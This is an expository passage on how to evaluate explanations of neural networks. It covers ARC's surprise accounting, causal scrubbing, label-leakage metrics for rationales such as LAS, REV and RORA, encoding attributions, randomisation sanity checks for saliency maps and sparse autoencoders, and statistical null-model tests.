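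A lookup table isn't always a bad explanation, though. A network that has memorised a list of unrelated telephone numbers may contain no pattern that would make the list shorter. On ARC's account, a table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total. If the network generalises, an explanation of how it does so may have a lower total than the table. Whether a table is good enough therefore depends on what other explanations exist, and someone who hasn't found a better one may not have looked hard enough.

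The method also needs many decisions. If a bank refuses half its applicants, a single refusal has a surprise of one bit, so any explanation that takes more than one bit to state makes the total longer. Over 200 decisions, the surprise is 200 bits. Suppose an auditor finds a rule about the debt-to-income ratio that takes 20 bits to state and predicts 95 per cent of the decisions. About 57 bits of surprise remain, for a total of about 77. The rule shortens the total because it applies to other people's forms as well as the applicant's, which also lets an auditor test it on counterfactual inputs.

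### Disputes about the count

Counting one bit for the final OR gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely and that no other gates were possible. This assumption is called a reference class, and nothing in the circuit determines the right one. With four equally likely types of gate, the final gate would take two bits and the seven pairs fourteen, for a total of 31 instead of 23. One could also object that it takes almost four bits to specify which of the 15 gates is meant. A defender can reply that every description requires a coding scheme, and that the bits needed for the scheme are spread over the whole circuit. Changes of this size are too small to reverse the comparison between 23 bits and 256, but they could easily reverse the one between 107.25 and 107.17. For trained networks, whose weights can take a huge range of values, there is no obvious reference class, and the problem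 remains unsolved.

A related dispute is whether surprise accounting is new. Statisticians already use the minimum description length principle, which recommends the model that minimises the combined length of its own description and of the data encoded with its help. ARC acknowledges that its total closely resembles the Bayesian information criterion, a related formula for choosing between statistical models. But surprise accounting and minimum description length can address different questions. If the data are the circuit's 256 outputs, minimum description length favours a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. In surprise accounting, the circuit is fixed and the aim is to explain why it behaves as it does.

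The auditor's rule could be an excellent short description of 200 decisions even if the bank's model never computes the ratio of debt to income. To show that the rule is also faithful, the auditor would have to derive the decisions from the model's own structure.

Length has several definitions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), distinguishes the number of things an explanation refers to, the number of bits needed to state it given some background theory, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. The second also depends on the recipient, since a concept she already knows takes fewer bits to mention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose subtracting an explanation's complexity from the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, which is almost ARC's sum with the sign reversed. An explanation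 passes their test if no small edit would improve this score. This is weaker than requiring the best score overall, but a researcher can check it without knowing every possible alternative.

A low total doesn't guarantee that anybody understands the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. They make a similar point about zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

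### Why swapping activations is not enough

Researchers can also test an account of a network by experiment. In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a method for doing this in *Causal Scrubbing*. Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of a network only checks whether the first number in its input is greater than 3. That part should then treat the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) alike. The experimenter runs the network on the first input, but replaces the part's activation (the values it passes on) with its activation on the second. If a part is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the experimenter can use its activation on any input. After making as many swaps as the hypothesis allows, the experimenter measures how much of the network's performance remains.

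This test is demanding for a specific hypothesis. Redwood Research applied it to a small network that classifies whether brackets are balanced. A broad hypothesis, about which three components inform the output and what each checks, preserved 93 per cent of the network's performance. When the researchers added claims about how the components do so, the figure fell to 72 per cent. The more specific hypothesis allowed more swaps, so it had more chances to fail.

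So a hypothesis can get a better score by claiming less. If it restates the network, so that every part matters and every detail of the input affects it, the experimenter can make no swaps and performance stays at 100 per cent. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* accepts that trivial rewritings, such as replacing a function with a lookup table, are always possible, and says the method is meant only to check faithfulness. In another experiment, Redwood Research raised a hypothesis's score from 35 to 86 per cent, partly by letting information flow along additional paths. Those paths may well be real, but the score alone cannot establish this, because each added path also rules out some swaps.

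*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) confirms that causal scrubbing can't detect whether a hypothesis is specific enough, or distinguish between hypotheses that always give the same outputs. A reply to the paper points out that the second limitation depends on how detailed the hypotheses are. If a hypothesis breaks a sorting procedure into its individual steps, the test can reveal that the network sorts in some other way. To make the extra detail count in a hypothesis's favour, a researcher still has to add a penalty for size, such as one for each part that the hypothesis marks as relevant.

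### What researchers have explained so far

ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. The networks that researchers have fully explained by such standards are tiny. Those in ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), which are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, while commercial language models have billions.

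The simplest network that ARC discusses has 10 parameters, reads two numbers and makes about one mistake in 13,000. To explain its accuracy, the researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions and compared two coefficients in each:

- the signs of the ten parameters, and whether four of them exceed 1 in size, cost 14 bits;
- the larger coefficient in each of four regions costs another 4 bits;
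- in the other two regions, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,000, which costs 22 bits.

The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

Checking every region would not work for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would soon take more bits than the weights themselves. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid many of the checks, and they believe they more or less understand it. They have not managed this for a network with 432 parameters, which is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons compute and used the idea to build a different network by hand, with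 an accuracy of 99 per cent, but they could not derive the trained network's accuracy from its weights. Their account of the five neurons is certainly informative, since nobody could have read it off the inputs and outputs, but full understanding is a much higher standard.

ARC now mostly uses another test, which includes a baseline. The baseline is an estimate of a network's accuracy from running it on random inputs, without looking inside. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the organisation's goal as beating this estimate by reasoning from the network's structure. The test compares the two methods' errors for the same amount of computation. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the conjecture that such reasoning can always at least match sampling could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. A trace of every input would fail this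 test, because it takes far more computation than a modest random sample.

So far, ARC has beaten sampling mainly on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Its best methods estimated the average output more accurately than sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation. But these methods rely on the weights being random, and they do not track the relationships between neurons that training creates. ARC hopes to handle trained networks by finding a compressed description of the weights that identifies the relationships worth tracking, though it doubts that the idea works exactly as proposed.

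## Written reasons and highlighted inputs that give away the answer

Surprise accounting requires a network's weights and so far works only on tiny networks. To judge the rationales that language models write, researchers usually give them to a predictor and check whether it can name the model's answer. A rationale can pass this test just by restating the answer. For example, a model asked where to keep mushrooms fresh might pick "refrigerator" from five options and explain that mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator. A reader can name the model's answer from this explanation without learning why the model preferred it to the other four. Researchers call this label leakage, where the label is the answer that the model chose.

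A rationale that leaks the answer can still be informative. "In the refrigerator, because cold slows the growth of mould" gives away the answer but also offers a reason for it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that human rationales leak the answer about 85 per cent of the time for commonsense questions and 97 per cent of the time for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Discarding every leaking rationale would leave researchers with few to study, so they need to measure what a rationale contributes apart from the answer.

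### Scoring leaking rationales separately

Hase and colleagues trained a predictor, built on Google's language model T5, to guess a model's answers from the question and the rationale together, from the question alone, or from the rationale alone. The question alone provides the baseline. A rationale counts as leaking if the predictor can name the answer from it without seeing the question. Each rationale earns +1 if the predictor is right only with its help, −1 if the predictor is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, is the average of two averages:

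LAS = ½ × (mean gain from leaking rationales + mean gain from non-leaking rationales)

Suppose 90 of 100 rationales leak. On those 90 examples, seeing the rationale raises the predictor's correct answers from 63 to 90, a gain of 30 percentage points. On the other ten, it lowers them from six to five, a loss of 10 points. The overall uplift is 26 points, but the LAS is only 10 because it gives the two groups equal weight, regardless of their size.

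This adjustment can reverse a ranking. One system answered commonsense questions and then wrote rationales for its answers. With those rationales, the predictor named 92.3 per cent of the system's answers, compared with 90.1 per cent for human rationales. But the human rationales had a LAS of 14.7 points, and the system's had −1.3.

Human ratings of the rationales would not have revealed this. In a survey by Hase and colleagues, crowdworkers' ratings were not clearly related to leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). The best predictor of a high rating was whether the rationale leaked the answer, although the difference was small (2.58 against 2.44 out of 5 on the commonsense questions).

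LAS reduces the credit for leaking but doesn't remove it. A rationale that only states the answer still earns a point whenever the predictor would have failed without it. If every rationale leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined.

### Comparing a rationale with an empty one

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, changed the baseline. They first join the question and the answer into a sentence, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", and call it a vacuous rationale. Then they measure how much the real rationale adds to it:

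REV = log₂ P(answer, given the vacuous sentence and the rationale) − log₂ P(answer, given the vacuous sentence)

Two trained evaluators, also built on T5, supply the probabilities. They don't receive the list of options, so they have to infer which part of the sentence is the answer and may assign it a probability below 1. Suppose the vacuous sentence alone gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.6, and the rationale about mould raises it to 0.9. The rationale then scores log₂(0.9/0.6), or about 0.58 bits. A rationale that repeats the vacuous sentence leaves the probability at 0.6 and scores zero. A rationale that points to the cupboard and lowers the probability to 0.3 scores −1 bit.

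Chen and colleagues compared the metrics on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with detailed human rationales. LAS gave vacuous rationales a high score and REV gave them a low one, which REV's definition nearly guarantees. REV also gave low scores to poor human rationales. The human rationales in ECQA had an average REV score of 0.79, but those in a set of sentence pairs averaged only 0.08, because many of them follow a template such as "A implies B".

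Crowdworkers then judged whether rationales for 230 ECQA questions supported the answer and how much information they added. They ranked human rationales first, followed by those from a model given the correct answer, those from a model that chose an answer and then explained it, and those from a model that wrote the rationale first. REV produced the same order, while LAS reversed the last two. The crowdworkers did not rate any vacuous rationales because Chen and colleagues had already trained them to recognise these as vacuous. Their ratings therefore support REV's ranking of ordinary rationales but do not independently test how it scores vacuous ones.

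### When the baseline already contains the answer

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) object in *RORA* that the vacuous sentence includes the answer. If a good evaluator gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.99 after reading that sentence, even a perfect rationale can add only log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits. Improving the evaluator would then make it harder to tell good rationales from bad ones.

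Their own metric, RORA, uses the question alone as the baseline and tries to neutralise the leak inside the rationale:

1. A small model learns to guess the answer from the rationale alone. Since it is too simple to follow an argument, the words it relies on are probably the ones that give the answer away.
2. A text generator rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, so that "the answer is True" also appears as "the answer is False".
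3. An evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty if its predictions work better on some versions than on others. It should learn to ignore the rewritten words.

The score is the gain in the log-probability of the answer when this evaluator reads the rationale as well as the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested the metrics on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human rationale for that question states that he is a person and that people can ride horses. A good metric should give those facts a high score, with or without the answer attached, and give the other two rationales in the table a low one. The metrics use different scales, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

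| Rationale | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts plus "The answer is True" | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Vacuous sentence | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA ranks the explanations correctly. REV gives its highest score, 0.147, to the bare answer, which is not quite the failure that the objection predicts. If the vacuous sentence had already made the evaluator certain of the answer, no explanation could have scored that high. The evaluator's prediction must still have been uncertain given that sentence, so REV counted a blunter statement of the answer as new information.

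REV did better on the multiple-choice questions in ECQA, scoring the human rationales at 0.284 and the vacuous ones at 0.013. LAS still scored the vacuous ones higher, at 0.425 compared with 0.365. Jiang and colleagues attribute REV's success there to the format, since an evaluator that isn't given the options can't predict the answer with certainty. But withholding the question also rewards rationales that just restate it, and one that did so scored 0.436 in one of their experiments.

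They also collected human ratings of rationales by four language models. People preferred GPT-4's, then GPT-3.5's, then those of two smaller models, and RORA scores put the models in the same order. REV gave its highest score to the model that people liked least. Across individual rationales, the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. A plain accuracy gain, with no control for leakage, also put the four models in the same order, so RORA's match with the human ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. RORA's main advantage appears in the table, where the researchers had planted the leaks.

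### Answers hidden in the choice of inputs

An attribution can leak the answer without words. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, describe a program that explains a classifier of cat and dog pictures by highlighting a single pixel, on one side of the picture for cats and on the other for dogs. The pixel may be plain background, but anyone who knows the code can tell the answer from its position. This can happen by accident. Puli and colleagues cite earlier work on recognising handwritten digits, in which explainers learned to highlight a black background pixel whose position revealed the digit more than 90 per cent of the time.

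They call such explanations encoding. An attribution contains the values of the highlighted inputs, and it also shows that the explainer chose these inputs and no others. The explanation encodes if the choice carries information about the answer that the values do not. In symbols, let y be the answer, v the set of highlighted inputs, and a their values. The explanation is encoding if, for some v and a that occur with positive probability,

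P(y | inputs v have values a, and the explainer chose v) ≠ P(y | inputs v have values a)

One of their constructions, retold here with loans, shows how an attribution that looks sensible can meet this definition. A bank decides 90 per cent of employees' applications by whether their income is above a limit, and 90 per cent of self-employed people's applications by whether their savings are above a limit. For the other 10 per cent of each group, it uses the other group's test. Half the applicants are employees, half have a high income and half have high savings, and these three traits are independent. An explainer highlights income for employees and savings for the self-employed, but never employment status.

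Suppose an explanation highlights an applicant's high income. The bank approves 70 per cent of applicants with a high income: 90 per cent of the employees and half of the self-employed, for whom income is irrelevant. The explainer highlights income only for employees, so this applicant's chance of approval is 90 per cent. The extra 20 points come from her employment status, which the explanation does not show. She might conclude that only income matters and then be rejected the next time she applies, after becoming self-employed.

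Erasure tests don't catch this. In two common versions, ROAR and FRESH, researchers remove the highlighted inputs and check whether a new model can still predict the answer from the rest. In the loan example it can't, because an employee's savings and employment status don't help predict the decision without her income. So the encoding explanation gets the best possible score.

Puli and colleagues propose a test called STRIPE-X, which has two parts. The first, an existing measure called EVAL-X, is the average log-probability of the answer given only the values of the highlighted inputs. The second is a penalty of 20 times the information that the choice of inputs adds about the answer. They use natural logarithms, so that one bit is 0.69. For the loan example, the scores work out as follows:

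| Highlighted inputs | EVAL-X | Information in the choice | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment status only | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Income or savings, depending on status | −0.44 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Employment status, and income or savings | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation first, but it ranks the encoding explanation above the non-encoding but useless one. That matters when a designer allows only one highlighted input to keep explanations short, since the complete explanation is then unavailable. With the penalty, the encoding explanation comes last. Puli and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty always ranks encoding explanations below non-encoding ones, provided the probabilities are correct. In practice, trained models estimate those probabilities, and errors can change the ranking.

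They also tested Meta's language model Llama 3 on invented reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." A second sentence said either "That is it" or "Oh wait, reverse the adjectives". Llama 3 had to judge the reviewer's opinion of the film and list every word it had based its choice on. In more than 70 per cent of cases it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied. Its explanations had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the −0.69 that any non-encoding explanation would get on this task.

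Designers can also try to prevent encoding during training. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) study systems in which one network selects inputs and another predicts the answer from them, with the rest set to zero. In their example, a café's profit depends on hot drinks in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather. The networks can develop a code in which a zero for the temperature means "warm", so the attribution omits the temperature on every warm day. Ellinson and colleagues instead replace the removed inputs with random values from the data, which are much harder to recognise than zeros. They found no leakage in their experiments, but guaranteeing this would require random values that fit the remaining inputs, which are difficult to generate.

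They credit an earlier method, REAL-X, with avoiding leakage too, but Puli and colleagues found that it encodes. When they let it highlight only one of a picture's four regions, it left out the region that determined where to look, just as the loan explainer left out employment status. The two findings are compatible. REAL-X trains its predicting network separately, on randomly chosen inputs, so the networks can't learn a shared code. But when limited to one region, the method can still score best by omitting the one that explains its choice.

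### What researchers use now

Recent papers tend to borrow the ideas behind LAS, REV and RORA without using the metrics themselves, and they have replaced T5 with much larger models. *Chart-RVR* (2025) uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5VL-72B to measure how much a rationale about a chart raises the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with the chart alone. The formula doesn't adjust for leakage, so a rationale that ends by stating the correct answer should score very well.

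*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) applies the information measure that underlies REV to rationales written by language models. Across seven datasets, the scores had a correlation of 0.895 with the rationales' average length. Longer rationales may contain more information, especially on harder tasks, but a researcher who finds a high score should check that it doesn't just reflect wordiness.

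Others ask a language model directly whether a rationale adds anything. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), GPT-4o lists whatever a rationale contains beyond the statement it supports, and the rationale counts as informative if the list has at least one item. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) has Qwen3-235B rate the new knowledge in a rationale from 1 to 5. Both methods penalise pure repetition, but the first would count an irrelevant or invented detail as new information. To avoid the leak, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the predictor predict the model's answer to a counterfactual input, so repeating the original answer may not help.

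Label leakage also affects tests that seem designed to prevent it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models of up to 15 billion parameters to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses people's professions from their biographies. The predictors saw explanations of some examples, then predicted the classifier's output on new ones. Even without examples or explanations, they scored above 70 per cent on several datasets. The classifier had got half the test items wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored only 50 per cent. The predictors must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes, and explanations changed their predictions very little.

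An earlier remedy was to hide the class names, for instance by calling "surgeon" Class_0, so that the predictor would have to rely on the explanations. Poché and colleagues added a baseline explanation that only matched Class_0 to "surgeon". With Qwen-3.5-9B as the predictor, this baseline beat every real concept-based explanation method they tested. The baseline contains no information about how the classifier works, but it lets the predictor go back to classifying the texts itself. They recommend including such a baseline in every test with hidden names and using more items that the classifier gets wrong.

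### Support for an answer and the model's reason for it

Removing the leak does not fix a more basic limitation of REV and RORA. Their scores depend on the question, the answer, the rationale and the evaluators, but not on the model whose decision needs explaining. If a different model gave the same answer for a different reason, the same rationale would get the same score. In the test with four language models, Jiang and colleagues supplied the answers and asked the models to justify them, so the rationales did not explain decisions the models had made. The bank employee never looked at the bank's model, but the employee's story about job security could score well on either metric because it adds a relevant consideration that is not on the form.

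A rationale can also get a high REV score when the answer it supports is wrong. Chen and colleagues scored the reasoning that two large language models wrote before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3 was right 77 per cent of the time and Google's LaMDA 59 per cent, but their average REV scores were 0.92 and 0.99. The rationales supported the wrong answers about as well as the right ones. That isn't necessarily a defect for someone who wants to know why a model made a mistake, but it means a high score is no reason to trust the answer.

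Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested more directly whether simulatability can identify a model's own reason. They made two versions of a language model that would give the same answer for different reasons, mostly by putting false facts in the prompt. For example, when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version should say no because she is a researcher, and the other because she is a lawyer. Each reason is faithful to only one version, so they checked how often a metric gave the faithful reason a higher score.

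With Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, simulatability scored the faithful reason above the unfaithful one in less than 8 per cent of pairs on every task. Ties also counted as failures, and a score based on right and wrong guesses produces many of them, so this result doesn't mean that the unfaithful reason scored higher in the remaining pairs. Ties are expected here because both reasons lead a reader to "no". Metrics with finer scores came closer to 50 per cent, the rate for random choice, and sometimes exceeded it, but none did so reliably across all the tasks and both models.

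## Tests on networks that have learned nothing

REV and RORA do not use the model, so neither can detect whether an explanation depends on it. To test this, researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers and run the whole explanation method again. The randomised network is a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question, because it has learned nothing about loans, animals or language. If the method still returns a convincing explanation, its equally convincing explanation of the trained network is no evidence of what that network learned. The bank employee's story about job security would fail this test because it was written without looking at the model.

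### Saliency maps that look right for any network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied the control to image classifiers. A saliency map is an attribution that gives every pixel a score, usually displayed as a picture. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and randomised its weights in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each step they compared the new map with the original.

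| Method | How it scores a pixel | After randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the output | map changes |
| GradCAM | slopes at the last convolutional layer, which give a coarse map | map changes |
| Guided Backprop | gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | no change |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | slopes multiplied by the pixel's own value | outline stays, signs change |

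Guided Backprop's maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to the network's architecture by analysing a single-layer network with a random filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are switched on. That pattern stays the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even an untrained network produces an outline. A user who supplies a photograph of a bird gets back the bird's outline, which restates the input.

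Integrated Gradients fails the test if a researcher compares only the sizes of the scores and passes if the comparison includes their signs. The bird remains visible after many steps of randomization because each score includes the pixel's own value. But the signs become scrambled, and the rank correlation between the signed scores and the original ones falls to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are random.

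In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but classified new images no better than chance. Guided Backprop's maps changed this time but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a casual viewer could have mistaken them for real explanations.

### Disputes about the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the test because of the images chosen. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a good map might highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They designed tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks should differ. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from a certain group determined the label. Guided Backprop's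 map of the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map of the random network highlighted both objects. The method therefore depends on the weights to some extent, but on ordinary photographs a user still cannot tell from its maps whether the network has learned anything.

The test can also be too lenient. A method scores better when its two maps are less similar, and Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that random noise scores almost perfectly because two noisy maps are unrelated. Gradients in such networks often resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

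Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Such a map changes only partly and so scores worse than noise. When they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop did better than plain gradients, reversing the earlier ranking. They accept that a good explanation must depend on the weights, but they reject the test as a way to rank methods.

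Tests that blur or delete pixels also rank attribution methods inconsistently. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compared more than 15 methods and found that the ranking depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. Even for a linear model, Integrated Gradients is optimal when pixels are replaced with zeros, while plain gradients are optimal when random noise is added. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two revised versions of the randomisation test, one that uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise and another that avoids biased measures of similarity.

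### Labels for the features of random networks

Later work applied the control to explanations of a network's internal states instead of pixels. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model then reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label for it, such as "economic development". To score the label, a language model uses it to judge whether the words marked in each passage are where the feature is active.

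In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: the model before any training, one with all its weights replaced by noise of the same mean and variance, and one that kept only the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input and output. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

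In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the trained model never received the same vector for a word twice. The scores fell almost to chance. The scores therefore depend on each word having a consistent vector. Random networks normally provide this, so an autoencoder can find features in them that simply detect a word. One feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaching, medical simulators and running shoes. It tracked the word's spelling rather than its meaning, so a correct label for it would only restate the input.

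In the later layers of the trained models, features were active on a wider variety of words, and some of these features still had labels that scored well. The random models had few such features. This difference was not visible in the average score, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the feature directions started at random and could then move until their cosine similarity to the starting point fell to 0.8, which leaves considerable room for learning. This version scored 0.88 for its labels, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. When researchers used the features to edit what the model says about a city, it scored up to 0.78, compared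 with about 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained autoencoder. With the directions fixed, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62. The experiment is strong evidence that good scores do not require freely learned features, but weaker evidence that they require no learning.

The scores are also unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features after changing one step of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 0.75 or more is good. When they changed only the random sample of example passages, reliability was between −0.08 and 0.35 for all four scoring methods and both language models. (The estimate can be slightly negative when there is no reliability.) For one method, the random sample accounted for 59 per cent of the variation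 and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7 per cent.

Average scores were much steadier. Heap and colleagues' comparison rests on averages over 100 features, so this problem affects it less than it would a claim about one feature. The problem is more serious for a researcher who picks the ten best-labelled features for closer study. For most of the scoring methods, the top tens from two draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

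### The dead salmon and the p-value

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 tests and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, about 500 will look significant by chance.

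*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that has since appeared in a revised version, applies the name to any explanation that a full analysis returns for a system with no relevant mechanism. It recommends a statistical test. The researcher scores the explanation of the real network, then runs the same method on B null models and scores those explanations too:

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

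Suppose 4 of 99 random networks score at least as well as the real one. Then p = (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05, where the added 1 counts the real network. If training made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would have a 5 per cent chance of finishing in the top five. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if the real network scores higher than all of them.

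The meaning of a low p-value depends on the choice of null model. Randomising all the weights tests whether the result depends on training at all. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the other weights tests whether it depends on more than the embeddings. Using partly trained networks can show whether it depends on the later stages of training.

The paper's appendix reports this test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Researchers often take a probe's success as a sign that the network represents the property. One set of probes read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, a language model from Google. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. This is probably because random networks still give "awful" and "superb" different vectors,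 and the probe can learn which vectors go with which sentiment. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

A third set of probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation, so anyone comparing the results only with guessing would have attributed to the network's layers information that was already in their input. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced the figure to about 38 per cent. Probes on the trained network's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, which is evidence that the layers learned something in training.

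### Why a restated output passes

If someone replaces the weights in the bank's model with random numbers, many refusals will become approvals, and the explanation will change from "your score was too low" to "your score was high enough". The explanation is therefore sensitive to the weights, as Adebayo and colleagues require. Their test detects explanations that ignore the model, but not those that repeat its answer.

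The p-value depends on how the researcher scores an explanation. Suppose a classifier judges 90 of 100 film reviews correctly, and each explanation merely repeats its verdict. If the researcher scores explanations by agreement with the reviews' true sentiment, random networks will score about 50, and the empty explanations will get the lowest possible p-value. If the score is instead agreement with the network's own output, the explanations will fit all 99 random networks perfectly, and p will be 1. This second version rejects the restated output, but it would also reject a complete printout of the network's arithmetic, which is just as accurate for a random network as for a trained one.

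### What a score of zero means

An attribution involves a null hypothesis about each input as well, because a score of zero suggests that the input does not matter. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, show that this can mean several things, which agree only under certain assumptions:

- Changing the input never changes the model's output. A weaker version says only that the slope is zero at one point.
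- The input is statistically unrelated to the outcome, either on its own or once the other inputs are known.
- The best available model would predict equally well without the input.
- Intervening on the input would not change the outcome in the world.

Suppose the bank's model never uses postcodes, but people in some areas earn less. The postcode has zero importance for the calculation, yet it still predicts who will be refused. Or suppose the form asks for both monthly and yearly income, and the model uses only the monthly figure. Monthly income adds no information once the yearly figure is known, so a method based on added information gives it a score of zero even though the model uses it. An applicant who learns that her postcode scored zero needs to know which definition of importance the bank chose.

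### Rival explanations that fit equally well

An explanation of a trained network can score higher than any obtained from a random network, even though other explanations fit the trained network just as well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces it to two causes. An explanation is underspecified if the observations are too few or too weak to rule out the alternatives, a common problem for attributions, probes and sparse autoencoders. The paper suggests restricting which explanations are allowed, for instance to simple ones. An explanation is overdetermined if the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects experiments that switch off parts of a network, and the remedy is to use more varied interventions.

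The appendix gives a minimal example, a network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An experimenter who switches off B finds that the output still equals the input, and concludes that A explains the behaviour. Switching off A instead would equally support the conclusion that B explains it.

| | Ordinary running | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
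|---|---|---|---|
| The network's output | same as input | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction if only A matters | same as input | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction if only B matters | same as input | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction if both matter | same as input | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations are perfect on ordinary inputs. Preferring short explanations makes the problem worse, because it rules out the correct one, which includes both units, and gives no reason to choose between the other two. Forcing each unit to 1 in turn leaves only the correct explanation. In a large network, however, a second pathway may be active only in some contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions would reveal it.

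## Experiments with planted rules

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a network to follow a rule they chose. They then know which explanation is correct and can check whether a method distinguishes it from incorrect ones.

### Backgrounds and tags

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network sorted pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97 per cent accuracy, which showed that it had learned to use the backgrounds. Its attributions correctly highlighted them.

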